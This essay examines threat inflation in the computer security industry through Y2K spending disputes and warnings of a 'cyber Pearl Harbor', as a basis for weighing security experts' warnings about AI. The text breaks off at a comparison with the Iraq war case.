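# Threat inflation in the security industry and how far to discount security experts' warnings about AI

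## Who gains when a security threat is exaggerated

Threat inflation means creating more concern about a danger than a disinterested analysis would justify. Political scientists apply the term mostly to wars and weapons programmes. Critics of the computer security industry apply it to hackers and viruses, and complain that the people who know most about attacks on computers also earn their living from other people's fear of those attacks.

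In a conference speech in early 2017, Ian Levy objected that "massively incentivised companies" were defining how the public saw the threat from hackers. Levy was technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on defending their computers. According to the BBC's *Security firms 'overstate hackers' abilities to boost sales'*, Levy accused security firms of portraying hackers as masterminds so that only the firms' own products, which Levy compared to a "magic amulet", seemed able to stop them. Many real attacks were crude, and one on a British telecoms company had used a technique older than the teenager suspected of carrying it out. Levy also had a stake in being believed, because the speech promoted the NCSC's own advice and defences when the agency was only a few months old.

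The complaint that security professionals exaggerate threats now matters for artificial intelligence, because governments, company boards and reporters ask them what AI will do. (Security professionals here include anyone who works to protect computer systems, whether for a security vendor, a consultancy, a government, a university or an ordinary company.) In its annual review, the NCSC (2024) warned businesses that AI was transforming the cyber threat and that criminals were using it to increase the volume and impact of their attacks. Other questions are further from security professionals' usual work, such as whether AI systems might act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop. If security professionals habitually overstate dangers, listeners should trust them somewhat less on all these questions, but if critics have exaggerated that habit, listeners who believe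 the critics may dismiss a true warning.

### What counts as inflation

Threat inflation is usually defined, following the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, as efforts by elites to stir up concern beyond "the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) used this definition to attack American cybersecurity policy, and added that legislators, defence contractors, journalists, academics and officials each have their own motives for exaggerating threats.

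Taken strictly, the wording covers only deliberate attempts, which is too narrow for most purposes because people can become more concerned than the facts justify without anyone intending it. The harder problem is that often nobody has done the disinterested analysis needed for comparison. Anderson, Böhme and colleagues, in *Security Economics and The Internal Market*, a 2008 report for the European Union's network security agency, complained that many of the available statistics were poor and came from security companies or police forces with a vested interest in reporting too much or too little. So anyone who calls a threat inflated is also making a claim about its true size, and needs evidence for that claim.

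An interest is the money, status or influence a speaker gains from being believed. It differs from a motive because it exists whether or not it motivates the speaker.

### Lying, bias and selection

Some exaggeration is deliberate. The security industry calls it FUD, short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. *Just say 'no' to FUD* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2009) defined it as the intentional exaggeration of fears to manipulate a decision-maker into approving a proposal or a budget. The post was a response to Anton Chuvakin, a security specialist who had openly defended FUD as "risk management at its best".

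Sincere bias is harder to spot, because a person can overstate a danger while honestly believing in it. People who deal with attacks every day may come to think attacks are more common or more dangerous than they are, and may feel they are doing good by saying so. Da Silva and Jensen (2022), in *Cyber security is a dark art*, found that the security chiefs they interviewed felt a sense of duty, even of calling. One spoke of wanting a relative to be able to use the internet without fear.

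Selection can also exaggerate a threat, even when nobody is dishonest or misjudges it. People who already worry about attacks are presumably likelier to choose a career in stopping them, and frightening discoveries spread further than dull ones. The breach figures that Anderson and colleagues collected show the second effect. The median American data breach in their sample exposed about 8,000 personal records, while the largest, at the retailer TJX, exposed 94 million. Only very large or unusual breaches still reached the news, so a newspaper reader would have mistaken extreme cases for typical ones even if every story was accurate. Scrutinising a single speaker won't reveal this distortion, because it comes from what was never published.

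### What each group stands to gain

Security vendors have the most obvious interest in exaggerating threats. For Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), the consultant Joseph Hubback interviewed more than a hundred people, about half of them chief information security officers. Hubback concluded that fear tactics and exaggerated product claims were common. He argued that buyers mostly cannot tell whether a product works, so a vendor gains little by improving it and a lot by being noticed among thousands of competitors. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on goods whose quality only the seller knows. In *The cybersecurity trust reality in 2026*, a survey by the vendor Sophos, 43 per cent of respondents said they lacked the skills or knowledge to assess vendors effectively.

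Security firms' spending fits that argument. Hubback cites a 2018 tally by Peter Cohen in which six large security firms spent 41 per cent of their revenue on sales and marketing, against 19 per cent at Cisco and 17 per cent at Microsoft. The six ranged from 24 per cent at Check Point to 62 per cent at FireEye. In SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity’s Marketing Dilemma*, a former analyst at the research firm Gartner recalled marketers whose bonuses depended on their company's place in Gartner's rankings, and argued that louder marketing costs less than a better product, at least for a while. Investors add to the pressure. The security executive Ilia Kolochenko told IFSEC Global that start-ups dependent on venture capital were "obliged to exaggerate the risks" to keep selling to customers they had already disappointed.

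More of this testimony is about oversold products than about oversold threats. Levy's amulet comparison covers both, but a firm can exaggerate how well its product works without exaggerating the threat. The witnesses also have interests of their own. Garrison Technology, a vendor, paid for Hubback's time, and the former Gartner analyst had moved to a vendor by the time of writing.

Consultancies sell judgement, and their fees depend on clients who think the danger is serious and cannot assess it themselves. One of Hubback's interviewees relied on partners to navigate the market because it was too busy to keep up with. Advisers face few consequences for a wrong warning. In *A Modest Proposal for Open Market Risk Assessment*, OShea, Mondl and Clancy (2016) went through the industry's incentives group by group and complained that almost nothing holds security experts to account for what they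 recommend.

Researchers who find flaws in software can win conference talks, press coverage, grants and bounties, which are payments from a software maker to whoever reports a flaw. These rewards tend to be greater for more serious flaws. Because the maker can test a reported flaw, researchers have little room to invent one, but they have more room to overstate what a criminal could do with it. Keeping a flaw secret can be more profitable than publicizing it. OShea and colleagues point out that brokers on a grey market, who buy undisclosed flaws, often pay far more than bounties do. University researchers also have an incentive to exaggerate, though a milder one. Two of the fifteen recommendations by Anderson and colleagues ask the EU agency to conduct or sponsor more research, which may be sound advice, but researchers also depend on such work for their income.

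Officials gain budgets and legal powers. Brito and Watkins explain that such spending survives because the few who receive it lobby hard, while the cost is spread so thinly over taxpayers that hardly anyone objects. Their Cold War example is the B-70 bomber, whose contracts were spread so widely that seventy of the then ninety-six US senators had a major part of the programme in their states. Da Silva (2022), in *Cyber security and the Leviathan*, reaches a similar conclusion through philosophy. Thomas Hobbes thought that citizens owe a state obedience in exchange for protection. Da Silva infers that such a state benefits when its citizens continue to feel threatened, and that mysterious, highly technical enemies suit it well. This argument is an interpretation of what officials gain and gives no evidence that they invent threats to get it. Da Silva allows that the benefit may be a happy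 accident.

Journalists gain because frightening stories attract readers. According to Help Net Security's *Cut the FUD*, press coverage of cyber incidents usually helps the vendors' cause. Reporters can also make an interested party's claim look independent. Brito and Watkins give an example from outside computing. In September 2002 the *New York Times* reported, relying on anonymous officials, that Iraq had been buying aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the report on television the same day, so the administration's own claim sounded to viewers as if it came from two sources.

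### What security chiefs admit

Some practitioners say they feel these pressures themselves. Da Silva, a working security chief and researcher, interviewed fifteen other chiefs and six senior business leaders at eighteen companies in 2019 and 2020, and both papers already mentioned draw on those interviews. Some of the chiefs used fear on purpose. One ran war games for the executive committee and described, in coarse terms, watching its members panic for half an hour. Another described the danger, then explained what the security team was doing about it. A third said it would be very easy to mislead a board, because its members do not know enough, and that this was a reason to take care to be honest.

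Da Silva and Jensen call the self-serving use of this position "cyber sophistry". A chief who predicts ever more sophisticated attacks becomes harder to replace and has a better case for a larger budget. Yet several interviewees expected to lose their job after a serious breach. That risk encourages a chief to tell the board that an attack is a matter of "when not if", since they may lose their job over a missed attack but only some credibility over a false alarm. But it also means, as Da Silva and Jensen observe, that a chief may be better off if the threats do not exist at all.

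Overdone warnings can backfire. One chief worried about "scaremongering". A chief executive had found that frightened staff complained less about security rules, but still tried to avoid constant "shroud-waving" because people stop taking it seriously.

The interviews show that security chiefs knowingly use fear. They do not show that any board heard something false, since a war game can terrify people with a realistic attack. They also cannot show how common the practice is, because Da Silva found the interviewees largely through professional contacts.

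### Reasons to play a threat down

In the late 1980s Ross Anderson, the EU report's lead author, worked for a major bank and truthfully told visiting security salesmen that it had suffered only a few modest losses from electronic crime. They accused him of lying. Vendors believed that banks hid most incidents to keep the public's confidence, a theory that suited them. Companies do have reasons to hide losses, but the vendors were wrong about this bank.

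A firm that admits to losing customers' data risks fines, lawsuits and a fall in its share price. After criminals obtained 163,000 credit reports from the data broker ChoicePoint, the regulator fined the company $15 million. California and then at least 34 other American states passed laws requiring firms to tell the people affected by a breach, and Anderson and colleagues show that reported breaches rose from 2004 as those laws spread. Firms had probably kept many breaches to themselves before then. British banks resisted a similar rule at home as inconvenient, although their American operations seemed to comply without difficulty.

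Software makers have a reason to call flaws in their products minor, because news of a flaw can hurt their sales. OShea and colleagues describe a market that rewards features, low prices and speed, so makers tend to add security later, if the product succeeds. The industry has also historically disclaimed legal liability for defects, so makers bear little of the harm that flaws do to customers.

Contracts keep other bad news private. Consultants and employees commonly sign confidentiality agreements, and some bounty programmes pay only if the finder keeps quiet. Hubback promised anonymity to get candid answers. The law can also silence people. Anderson and colleagues warned that some EU countries had made it a crime to possess "hacking tools", in terms that could cover researchers who use them to find flaws. Companies sometimes threaten to sue researchers who publish. Firms that test security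 products face similar trouble. The vendor CrowdStrike sued the testing company NSS Labs in 2017.

Governments can have reasons to understate threats. Anderson and colleagues note that police forces have every incentive to discourage people from reporting minor crimes, because this keeps crime figures low. Officials can also underestimate a threat without such a motive. ITPro's *NCSC founder details 'biggest regret' in underestimating organised cyber crime* reports that Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, where Levy worked, admitted underestimating organised cyber crime.

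Security vendors have as much to gain from understating the threat that remains for their customers as from exaggerating the threat to everyone else. A company that called attackers unstoppable would have nothing to sell, so it must also say that its product can cope with them. Hubback found that many products come without a clear account of their limits.

### Kind, size and timing

A warning can be right about the kind of danger but wrong about its size and timing. Suppose a consultant announces that criminals will use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to shut half of a country's hospitals within a year. They end up shutting four hospitals over three years. A hospital that backed up its records because of the warning did well to listen, but one that cancelled a new ward to pay for defences may not have.

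Critics of the industry often accept that a threat is real but dispute its size. Brito and Watkins call the risks from criminals and hostile states "no doubt real and pressing", but object to talk of catastrophe. Levy never denied that hackers break into companies, only that they need to be geniuses to do it. Self-interest, too, probably influences claims about a threat's size and timing more than claims about its existence. People with quarterly sales targets gain by making a threat seem urgent, and people requesting budgets gain by making it seem large, but there are so many real attackers that they seldom need to invent one.

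Discounting a claim means giving it less weight because the speaker stands to gain from it, while dismissing it means treating that interest as proof that the claim is false. An interest never proves that. A locksmith who says a lock is broken hopes to sell a new one, but the lock may still be broken. How much to discount the claim depends on how likely the locksmith would have been to say the same about a working lock. The customer can also check the claim directly by trying the door.

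## The Year 2000 bug

The Year 2000 bug, often called Y2K, was a fault in how computers stored dates. From the 1960s, programmers commonly wrote years with two digits, so that 1965 became 65, because storage was expensive and a punched card held only 80 characters. Many of their programs were still running decades later. A program that calculated ages subtracted the year of birth from the current year. For a woman born in 1965, it correctly calculated 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000. It might then crash, drop the minus sign and treat her as 65, or send the wrong figure to other systems.

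Similar mistakes had already happened. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) recalls that in 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona in the United States, who was 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds. Her birth year was recorded as "88", and subtracting 88 from 92 gave an age of 4.

Nobody had to take the danger's existence on trust, and everyone knew roughly when it would arrive. People argued about its size and still do, because very little went wrong after governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs.

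### Who warned, and who was paid

Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, got the computer industry's attention in 1993 with a magazine article called "Doomsday 2000". He told Columbia Engineering that the bug was a full-time job from then until 2000. The alarm grew after 1997, when people realised that the fault might also affect embedded systems, the chips inside lifts, pumps and power stations. Some forecasts were apocalyptic. The computer scientist Peter Norvig quotes the software author Edward Yourdon, who wrote in March 1998 that New York, Chicago and a dozen other cities were "going to resemble Beirut in January 2000". Yourdon had already moved to rural New Mexico, which suggests that his fear was sincere. A column in Communications of the ACM suggested that computing gurus become sincerely pessimistic because clients call them in only for big problems, so they see little else.

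The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, had nothing to sell but was also worried. It concluded in 1998 that significant short-term economic harm was likely and that people still underestimated the problem. Official forecasts became milder as the date approached. By November 1999 the U.S. Department of Commerce expected no lasting effect on total output. Since September, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a UN-backed body that helped national programmes share information, had been predicting few serious disruptions, if any.

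Forecasts about embedded chips, which had inspired the most frightening predictions, changed most. In late 1998 and early 1999 the projected failure rate was 2 to 3 per cent. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put it at 0.001 per cent, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The earlier projection was at least two thousand times too high.

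Estimates of worldwide spending range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that the evidence for them is poor. The Senate committee put American spending at $100 billion, of which the federal government spent $8.5 billion. Much of the money went to consultancies, to firms that sold tools for scanning old code, and to programmers who came out of retirement for high salaries. The consultancy Deloitte hired an aircraft hangar and filled local hotels with its staff just to handle the work for General Motors in Europe. Equipment makers also gained, and Thomas says some forced customers to upgrade by refusing to certify machines they knew had never contained a clock.

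The economist John Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2004) describes Gartner, an American firm that sells technology research and advice, as a leader both in promoting concern about the bug and in advising companies on how to deal with it. Its best-known estimate was that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. Westword's *Profits of Doom* portrayed the firm as pumping out Y2K studies, and quoted a software consultant, Nicholas Zvegintzov, who called the whole business a "racket". Gartner also warned, according to E-Commerce Times, that the experts whom companies hired to fix the bug might steal billions of dollars. Computerworld (1999) reported that a Gartner analyst, Lou Marcoccio, said at the firm's own conference that year that companies were wrong to expect most failures in the weeks around New Year. This implied that they should stay on guard for longer. Gartner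 then forecast that electricity supplies would remain "more or less stable" when the Y2K consulting business was about to end, and Everything Zoomer's *The Y2K Challenge* remarked on the timing.

A disinterested forecaster might also have become calmer during 1999, because test results were improving. Gartner's cost estimate was close to what others later thought the world had spent, but this is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because companies that believed the estimate may have set their budgets by it. Cap Gemini, a consultancy that also sold Y2K services, gave a much higher estimate, which Cabanis-Brewin (1999) reported in *Y2K* as nearly $900 billion.

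### Quiggin's case that most of the money was wasted

Quiggin had written sceptical newspaper columns about the bug in 1998 and 1999, when believers called people like him "Pollyannas", so he had a reputation to defend afterwards. He begins by arguing that software has always been full of errors. Organisations cope with them daily, and where they cannot tolerate a failure, they install independent backups or design the machine to stop safely. Simple programs had presumably miscounted dates in every leap year since the 1960s, and nobody had thought the results worth reporting.

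Quiggin then compares places that prepared with places that did not. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. Neither Italy nor Eastern Europe suffered significant failures, and nor did small firms, many of which had done little. The American government's Y2K council replied that small firms had probably fixed their problems too quickly for anyone to hear of them. It cited surveys in which over 70 per cent of companies had already had Y2K glitches before the rollover, almost all unnoticed by the public. Quiggin points out that this describes "fix on failure", repairing a system only when it goes wrong, and that it had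 evidently worked.

Quiggin's most original argument uses Gartner's own figures. Many computer systems deal with future dates, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so the fault was bound to appear early in some places. Gartner estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur in 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and 55 per cent during the rest of 2000. That implies about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999 (65 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.9). But nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio implied none in 2000. Quiggin concludes that the evidence was decisive by the middle of 1999, and that fixing systems only after they failed would have been enough for all but the few on which an organisation's survival depended. By this reckoning, Australia wasted most of the estimated A$12 billion it spent, and the world wasted most of its spending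 of up to US$500 billion.

The calculation was a good reason to relax, but it is weaker than Quiggin makes it. Many large organisations had already repaired the systems that would meet the year 2000 first, so 1999 was a test of a partly repaired world. Zero is also a less precise result than it looks. If failures strike independently and three critical ones were to be expected in 1999, chance would still have produced none about one time in twenty, and Gartner's ratio would then have implied five or six in 2000. Even so, Thomas reasoned in much the same way at the time. He told Columbia Engineering that he was fairly confident by late 1999 because failures had not been multiplying as the date approached. (He stored dried food and filled the baths with water anyway.)

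Quiggin puts more weight on how organisations assign blame than on the people who sold repairs, who in his view amplified and took advantage of an existing concern. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for saving money and might be fired or sued if anything broke, while one who ordered a full repair could credit it for a quiet New Year. An anonymous IT manager described that pressure in Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*. He had told senior colleagues, who were influenced by a leading consulting company, that they were overspending. They reprimanded him, and he went back to writing contingency plans.

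### Thomas's case that the repairs averted serious harm

Thomas led Deloitte's international Y2K services for several years in the 1990s and later audited the Y2K programme of Britain's air traffic control service, so he is defending work he was paid to do and supervise. He also knows what the engineers found, and he concedes that suppliers and consultants with something to sell exaggerated the threat to some extent.

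Thomas's first evidence comes from tests. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set the clocks in a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing to happen, and the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did the same at an American car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire. His own consultants found an error on BP's oil platforms that BP said justified the cost of its whole programme. Such tests are strong evidence because they show directly what an unrepaired system would have done.

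However, a list of alarming discoveries does not show how common the faults were, and people more readily remember the tests that found something. One of Thomas's examples does include the number tested. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. It found date faults in 4 per cent of those, which is three or four machines. Kraft considered every controller critical because it has to destroy food if it cannot tell whether a line has cooked it properly. So the faults were rare but worth finding, and Kraft could not have known which machines had them without testing.

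Thomas lists dozens of failures that still occurred, most of them trivial, such as a video shop in New York State that charged a customer $91,250 for a film supposedly a hundred years overdue. The most alarming entry is the shutdown of fifteen nuclear reactors in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. That figure comes from a wire story that is no longer online, and it is hard to reconcile with the Senate committee's list of American incidents, where the only nuclear entries are minor glitches in non-safety systems at seven plants. Without better evidence, the shutdowns can't count for much.

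The medical failure is better documented and more serious. In January 2000, PathLAN, a computer system used by nine British hospitals, began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women. Age affects the estimated risk that a baby has Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and the hospitals told some who were at high risk that they needed no further tests. Nobody caught the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. Quiggin's policy of fixing systems when they fail works only if somebody notices the failure, and PathLAN kept producing plausible answers.

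Thomas replies that Italy and other late starters benefited from repairs that others had paid for. When a manufacturer corrected its product, every customer could get the correction. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports that only six to eight companies made the control systems that caused most concern in power grids, pipelines and water networks. Repair also became much cheaper. Correcting a line of business code cost one or two dollars in 1996, and experts expected the cost to pass four dollars by 1998, but automated tools cut it to a few cents.

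Multinational companies directly helped others fix the bug. When Italy's newly appointed coordinator asked the country's main utilities about it, they said it was already fixed. According to Umpleby, multinationals had been working with the utilities and nobody had told the government. The news report *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* adds that Motorola's $225 million budget covered help for its Asian suppliers and overtime for staff who supported paging and radio networks in Italy.

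Italy had also spent more than its reputation suggested. Thomas cites estimates that it spent $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 per line in the United States. Telephone lines served as a rough measure of how computerised a country was. Because Italy spent about half as much as the United States by this measure and received free help, its experience cannot show what would have happened without repairs.

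Quiggin had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices that each needed checking, work done elsewhere could not have saved Italy. If it could have, Australia should have followed Italy's example and waited. The first objection holds against the original warnings, which did call for checking almost everything, but it does not apply to Thomas's account of shared fixes. The second is fair to Australia's planners only in hindsight, because somebody had to do the early work and nobody knew in 1997 how cheap the later work would be.

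Bulgaria is harder for Thomas to explain. On the International Y2K Cooperation Center's index, which adjusts spending for the number of automated systems in a country, Sweden spent $318 and Bulgaria $2. Cheaper tools could explain much of that gap, but the index measures spending rather than repairs, so it can't be used to determine how much of the work Bulgaria skipped.

### The dispute over a "hype tax"

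In January 2000 the market research company International Data Corporation (IDC) estimated that the world had overspent on the bug by about $70 billion. According to Computerworld, this consisted of $40 billion to $50 billion on unnecessary repairs, $19.9 billion on contingency planning and $6.5 billion on extra staff over the New Year. John Gantz, who led the research, called the excess a "hype tax" and blamed politicians, the media and consultants.

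Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, called this flawed logic. According to Barton's *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*, Logan objected that IDC had judged the danger by countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on technology. He compared IDC to a homeowner who regrets paying for fire insurance because the house did not burn down.

The insurance comparison is only partly right. A house that is still standing does not show whether the premium was wasted or reasonable, because that depends on how likely a fire was, which is the point in dispute. Both men also had an interest in the answer. Logan had run a national programme, and IDC said it had been telling clients for two years that Y2K would not be catastrophic, so a finding that the threat was hyped made its advice look good.

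IDC's figure is also less damning than the headlines suggested. The same research project put total worldwide spending at $320 billion, so even this critic thought more than three-quarters of the money was well spent. Quiggin thinks most of it was wasted, and such a wide disagreement shows how little anyone measured.

### A security engineer's survey

Ross Anderson, whose bank had lost so little to electronic crime in the 1980s, published *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) three weeks before the rollover. He was then teaching computer security at Cambridge University and sitting on its Y2K committee, and he had reasons to believe both sides of the Y2K debate. In 1986 his manager at the bank had warned that its new accounting software stored years as two digits. He said the software would start to fail 180 days before the millennium, when customers opened 180-day deposits, and would eventually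 take down ordinary current accounts. The bank's leadership rejected the warning, the manager resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune on the repair.

On the other side, Anderson remembered an earlier scare. Computer makers had sponsored research claiming that the average firm could not survive long without its computers, because they hoped to sell each customer a second mainframe as a backup. Then in the early 1990s an IRA bomb in the City of London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms, and there were no reports of any of them going out of business.

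In July 1998 Anderson told colleagues that he put the chance of serious national disruption at 5 per cent, lesser but significant disruption at 15 per cent, indirect harm from business failures abroad at 60 per cent, and no measurable damage at 20 per cent. The university then listed and checked its systems. Its more than 150 departments, colleges and institutes made a varied sample that included hospital departments, laboratories with dangerous equipment, and colleges that operated much like hotels.

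Most of the systems were fine. Many of the faulty ones only needed the date reset by hand, and others would print a wrong date that did not matter to their users. Manufacturers supplied patches for all the major equipment, such as medical scanners. The university had to replace a few laboratory instruments, door locks and burglar alarms. Anderson concluded that none of the faults would have seriously harmed the university's operations if everyone had ignored them until January, and that most of the effort had been wasted. He thought a typical small business owner who was doing nothing about the bug was acting quite rationally.

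The survey also found exaggeration among people with nothing to sell. Some departments said they had to replace computer models that others had listed as needing only a new date. One asked for a new microwave oven for its staff room. Anderson called most of the errors in the returns opportunism.

Anderson published before the date, so he wrote without hindsight, and he was correcting fears that he had helped to spread. He still erred on the side of alarm, since he expected major industrial accidents in some countries and would not have been surprised to see a large company collapse. A university is also an easier case than a bank or an electricity grid. Its most expensive equipment was safe partly because the makers had issued patches, as Thomas would argue.

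The public heard little of this. Anderson complained that his warnings in 1997 and 1998 had received "massive coverage", but journalists found his reassurance boring. Umpleby reports that the press answered "Good news is no news" when people asked why it had not publicised the good news about repairs.

### Telling "averted" from "overblown"

Under what is called the prevention paradox, a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster looks afterwards like a false alarm. The quiet of 1 January 2000 therefore could not by itself settle whether the danger had been exaggerated, because either successful repairs or an inflated threat could explain it. At 9.30 p.m. on 31 December, before midnight had reached Washington, the American energy secretary, Bill Richardson, declared that the danger "was not hyped" (Nextgov, 1999).

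People whose warnings were wrong also benefit from the paradox. Security vendors had predicted a wave of computer viruses over the New Year, and it never came. Vincent Gullotto of the anti-virus company Network Associates told Computerworld that it had been a "nonevent", and gave part of the credit to customers who had updated their software in advance. He may have been right, but he offered no comparison with customers who had not updated. Without one, a vendor could give the same explanation after a false alarm.

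Comparing the prepared with the unprepared can show whether the preparation was needed, but only if the unprepared depended on the same kinds of system, did not benefit from other people's repairs, and had their failures recorded. Comparisons between whole countries met none of these conditions well. Countries differed in how much they used computers, and late starters received patches and help from abroad. Many set their clocks back or switched to manual operation. Records were also poor. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported some there.

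Small firms in rich countries make a fairer comparison, since they used ordinary computers and many had done nothing. They also benefited from their suppliers' patches, but they would have received those without a campaign telling every small firm to hire an expert. The Senate committee's list of incidents, which it could not verify individually, includes malfunctions in the finance, personnel or production systems of more than 15 per cent of French small businesses. If that is right, the bug was common among these businesses but did so little damage that hardly anyone remembers it.

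The best evidence comes from individual systems rather than comparisons between organisations. Setting the clock forward on an unrepaired machine shows what the fault would have done to that machine, regardless of what happened in Italy. Failures in systems that repairers missed, such as PathLAN, give similar evidence after the date change.

For the critical systems of large organisations, these observations suggest that repairs averted serious failures. Tests found faults that would have stopped reactors and production lines, and Anderson's bank could not have run its accounts without repairs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center judged that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely, which is plausible, though the Center had an interest in presenting the effort as a success. Quiggin now accepts much of this. In a comment on *Y2K*, an essay Quiggin wrote 25 years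 after the event, a programmer recalled finding faults that would have affected laboratories testing samples from millions of patients. Quiggin replied that the repair effort had been a success for large organisations whose vital systems relied on correct dates. Failures in several large companies would have been expensive and occasionally dangerous, but engineers would have started repairing them the same day, and none of this evidence shows that civilisation would have collapsed.

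For almost everything else, "overblown" fits better. The Cambridge survey, the evidence from small firms and the tests of embedded chips all support this. Even the Cooperation Center admitted that serious risks had turned out to be confined to a few situations. It explained that a Y2K "failure" in equipment with embedded chips often meant that managers got incorrect information while the service carried on, and that too few people had asked "So what?" when they heard that a machine was not ready. Nobody can say how much of the money went to each group of systems, because neither the American nor the Australian government seriously evaluated what its spending had achieved.

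The Cooperation Center also found that people had too heavily discounted some speakers who had a stake in the matter. Before the rollover, outside analysts had dismissed the assurances of national Y2K coordinators as self-serving, since governments want to prevent panic. The coordinators' predictions almost always proved more accurate than the analysts' own. The Center explained that coordinators tended to be cautious because they knew their systems and would have to answer for the results. The Center was praising its own network, but the outcome supports its claim, and the Finnish gas company is an independent example. Finland depended entirely on Russian gas, and when others feared that Russian supplies would fail, the company correctly said that they would not.

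Some writers on AI safety cite Y2K as a success to repeat. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, an online essay based on Thomas's lecture, praises the international coordination behind the repairs. The essay and the comments beneath it also suggest why the bug was an easier problem than most. It had a fixed deadline and no adversary who adapted to each repair, and anyone who doubted the warning could test it by changing a computer's clock.

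## Predictions of catastrophic cyberattack

Another warning of the 1990s was that hackers would one day cripple America's power, transport and banks in a surprise attack comparable to Japan's bombing of Pearl Harbor in 1941, which killed about 2,400 people. This warning had no deadline and no simple test, because it depended on what an enemy might choose to do. Critics call such stories cyber-doom scenarios, meaning hypothetical cyberattacks whose effects match those of a war or a great natural disaster.

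### From Schwartau to Panetta

The security writer Winn Schwartau coined the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" while testifying to Congress in 1991 and later worked for a security vendor, according to *Winn Schwartau*, a profile in the Journal of Information Warfare. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) quotes the futurist Alvin Toffler, who said in 1994 that terrorists or rogue states could shut down the American banking system from Libya, Tehran or Pyongyang. Toffler cited a former intelligence official who said $1 million and twenty people would be enough. In 1995 Ronald Gove of SAIC, a contractor that sold computer security, said an attacker needed little more than a PC, a modem and patience, according to an archive of predictions at Elon University.

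Officials soon took up the phrase. In *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'*, the journalist David Perera (2012) found that CIA director John Deutch used it in June 1996. A month later, deputy attorney general Jamie Gorelick told senators that such an attack would come "at some point". By 1998, Senator Jon Kyl considered the comparison too mild. Some independent experts agreed with the officials. The computer scientist Peter Neumann and the hacker group L0pht testified at a Senate hearing that year that massive coordinated attacks on infrastructure were possible (U.S. Senate, *S. Hrg. 105-614*).

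The most detailed scenario appeared in *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by Robert Knake and Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser who had correctly warned about al-Qaeda before 2001. They described refineries exploding, chemical plants releasing chlorine, airliners colliding and trains derailing, with several thousand Americans dead and cities about to run out of food. They wrote that several countries could do this "today, in fifteen minutes".

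Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, gave the best-known version of the warning in a speech to business executives in New York in October 2012. In the speech, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), he said that a hostile nation or extremist group could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said that several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor". As evidence he cited a recent flood of traffic that had slowed the websites of American banks, and Shamoon, a virus that had ruined more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company. He also said that intruders had got into the control systems of some American infrastructure, but gave no details. The organisers had promised newly declassified information,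 but *Pentagon Chief Reveals ‘Classified’ Cyber Threats … That You Read in August*, a commentary republished by the think tank Brookings, pointed out that the information had been on security websites for two months.

Panetta asked the audience to support the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which was stuck in the Senate, and mentioned that his department was spending more than $3 billion a year on cybersecurity. He was careful to say what attackers "could" do and gave no date or probability. He had been less careful in June, when, according to Perera, he told a Senate hearing that the technology to paralyse the country already existed and that the risk was high.

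At least one of the people who gave early warnings of a catastrophic cyberattack exaggerated on purpose. In *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020), James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a man who wrote one of the first reports to warn of such an attack. Someone later asked the man, whom Lewis does not name, why he had predicted a cyber Pearl Harbor when it was clearly not going to happen. He replied that he had hoped to scare people into action. This account is secondhand, but there is seldom better evidence that someone exaggerated deliberately.

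Lawson and Michael Middleton later traced the phrase from 1991 to 2016. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, they concluded that government officials had done the most to spread it, that news media had repeated the officials' claims uncritically, and that the claims were often vague about who would attack. Vendors and contractors benefited too, but the officials gained budgets and powers rather than sales.

### The comparison with Iraq

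Brito and Watkins criticized American cybersecurity policy a year before Panetta's speech. They compared the warnings with the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq in 2003 and found the same faults in both.

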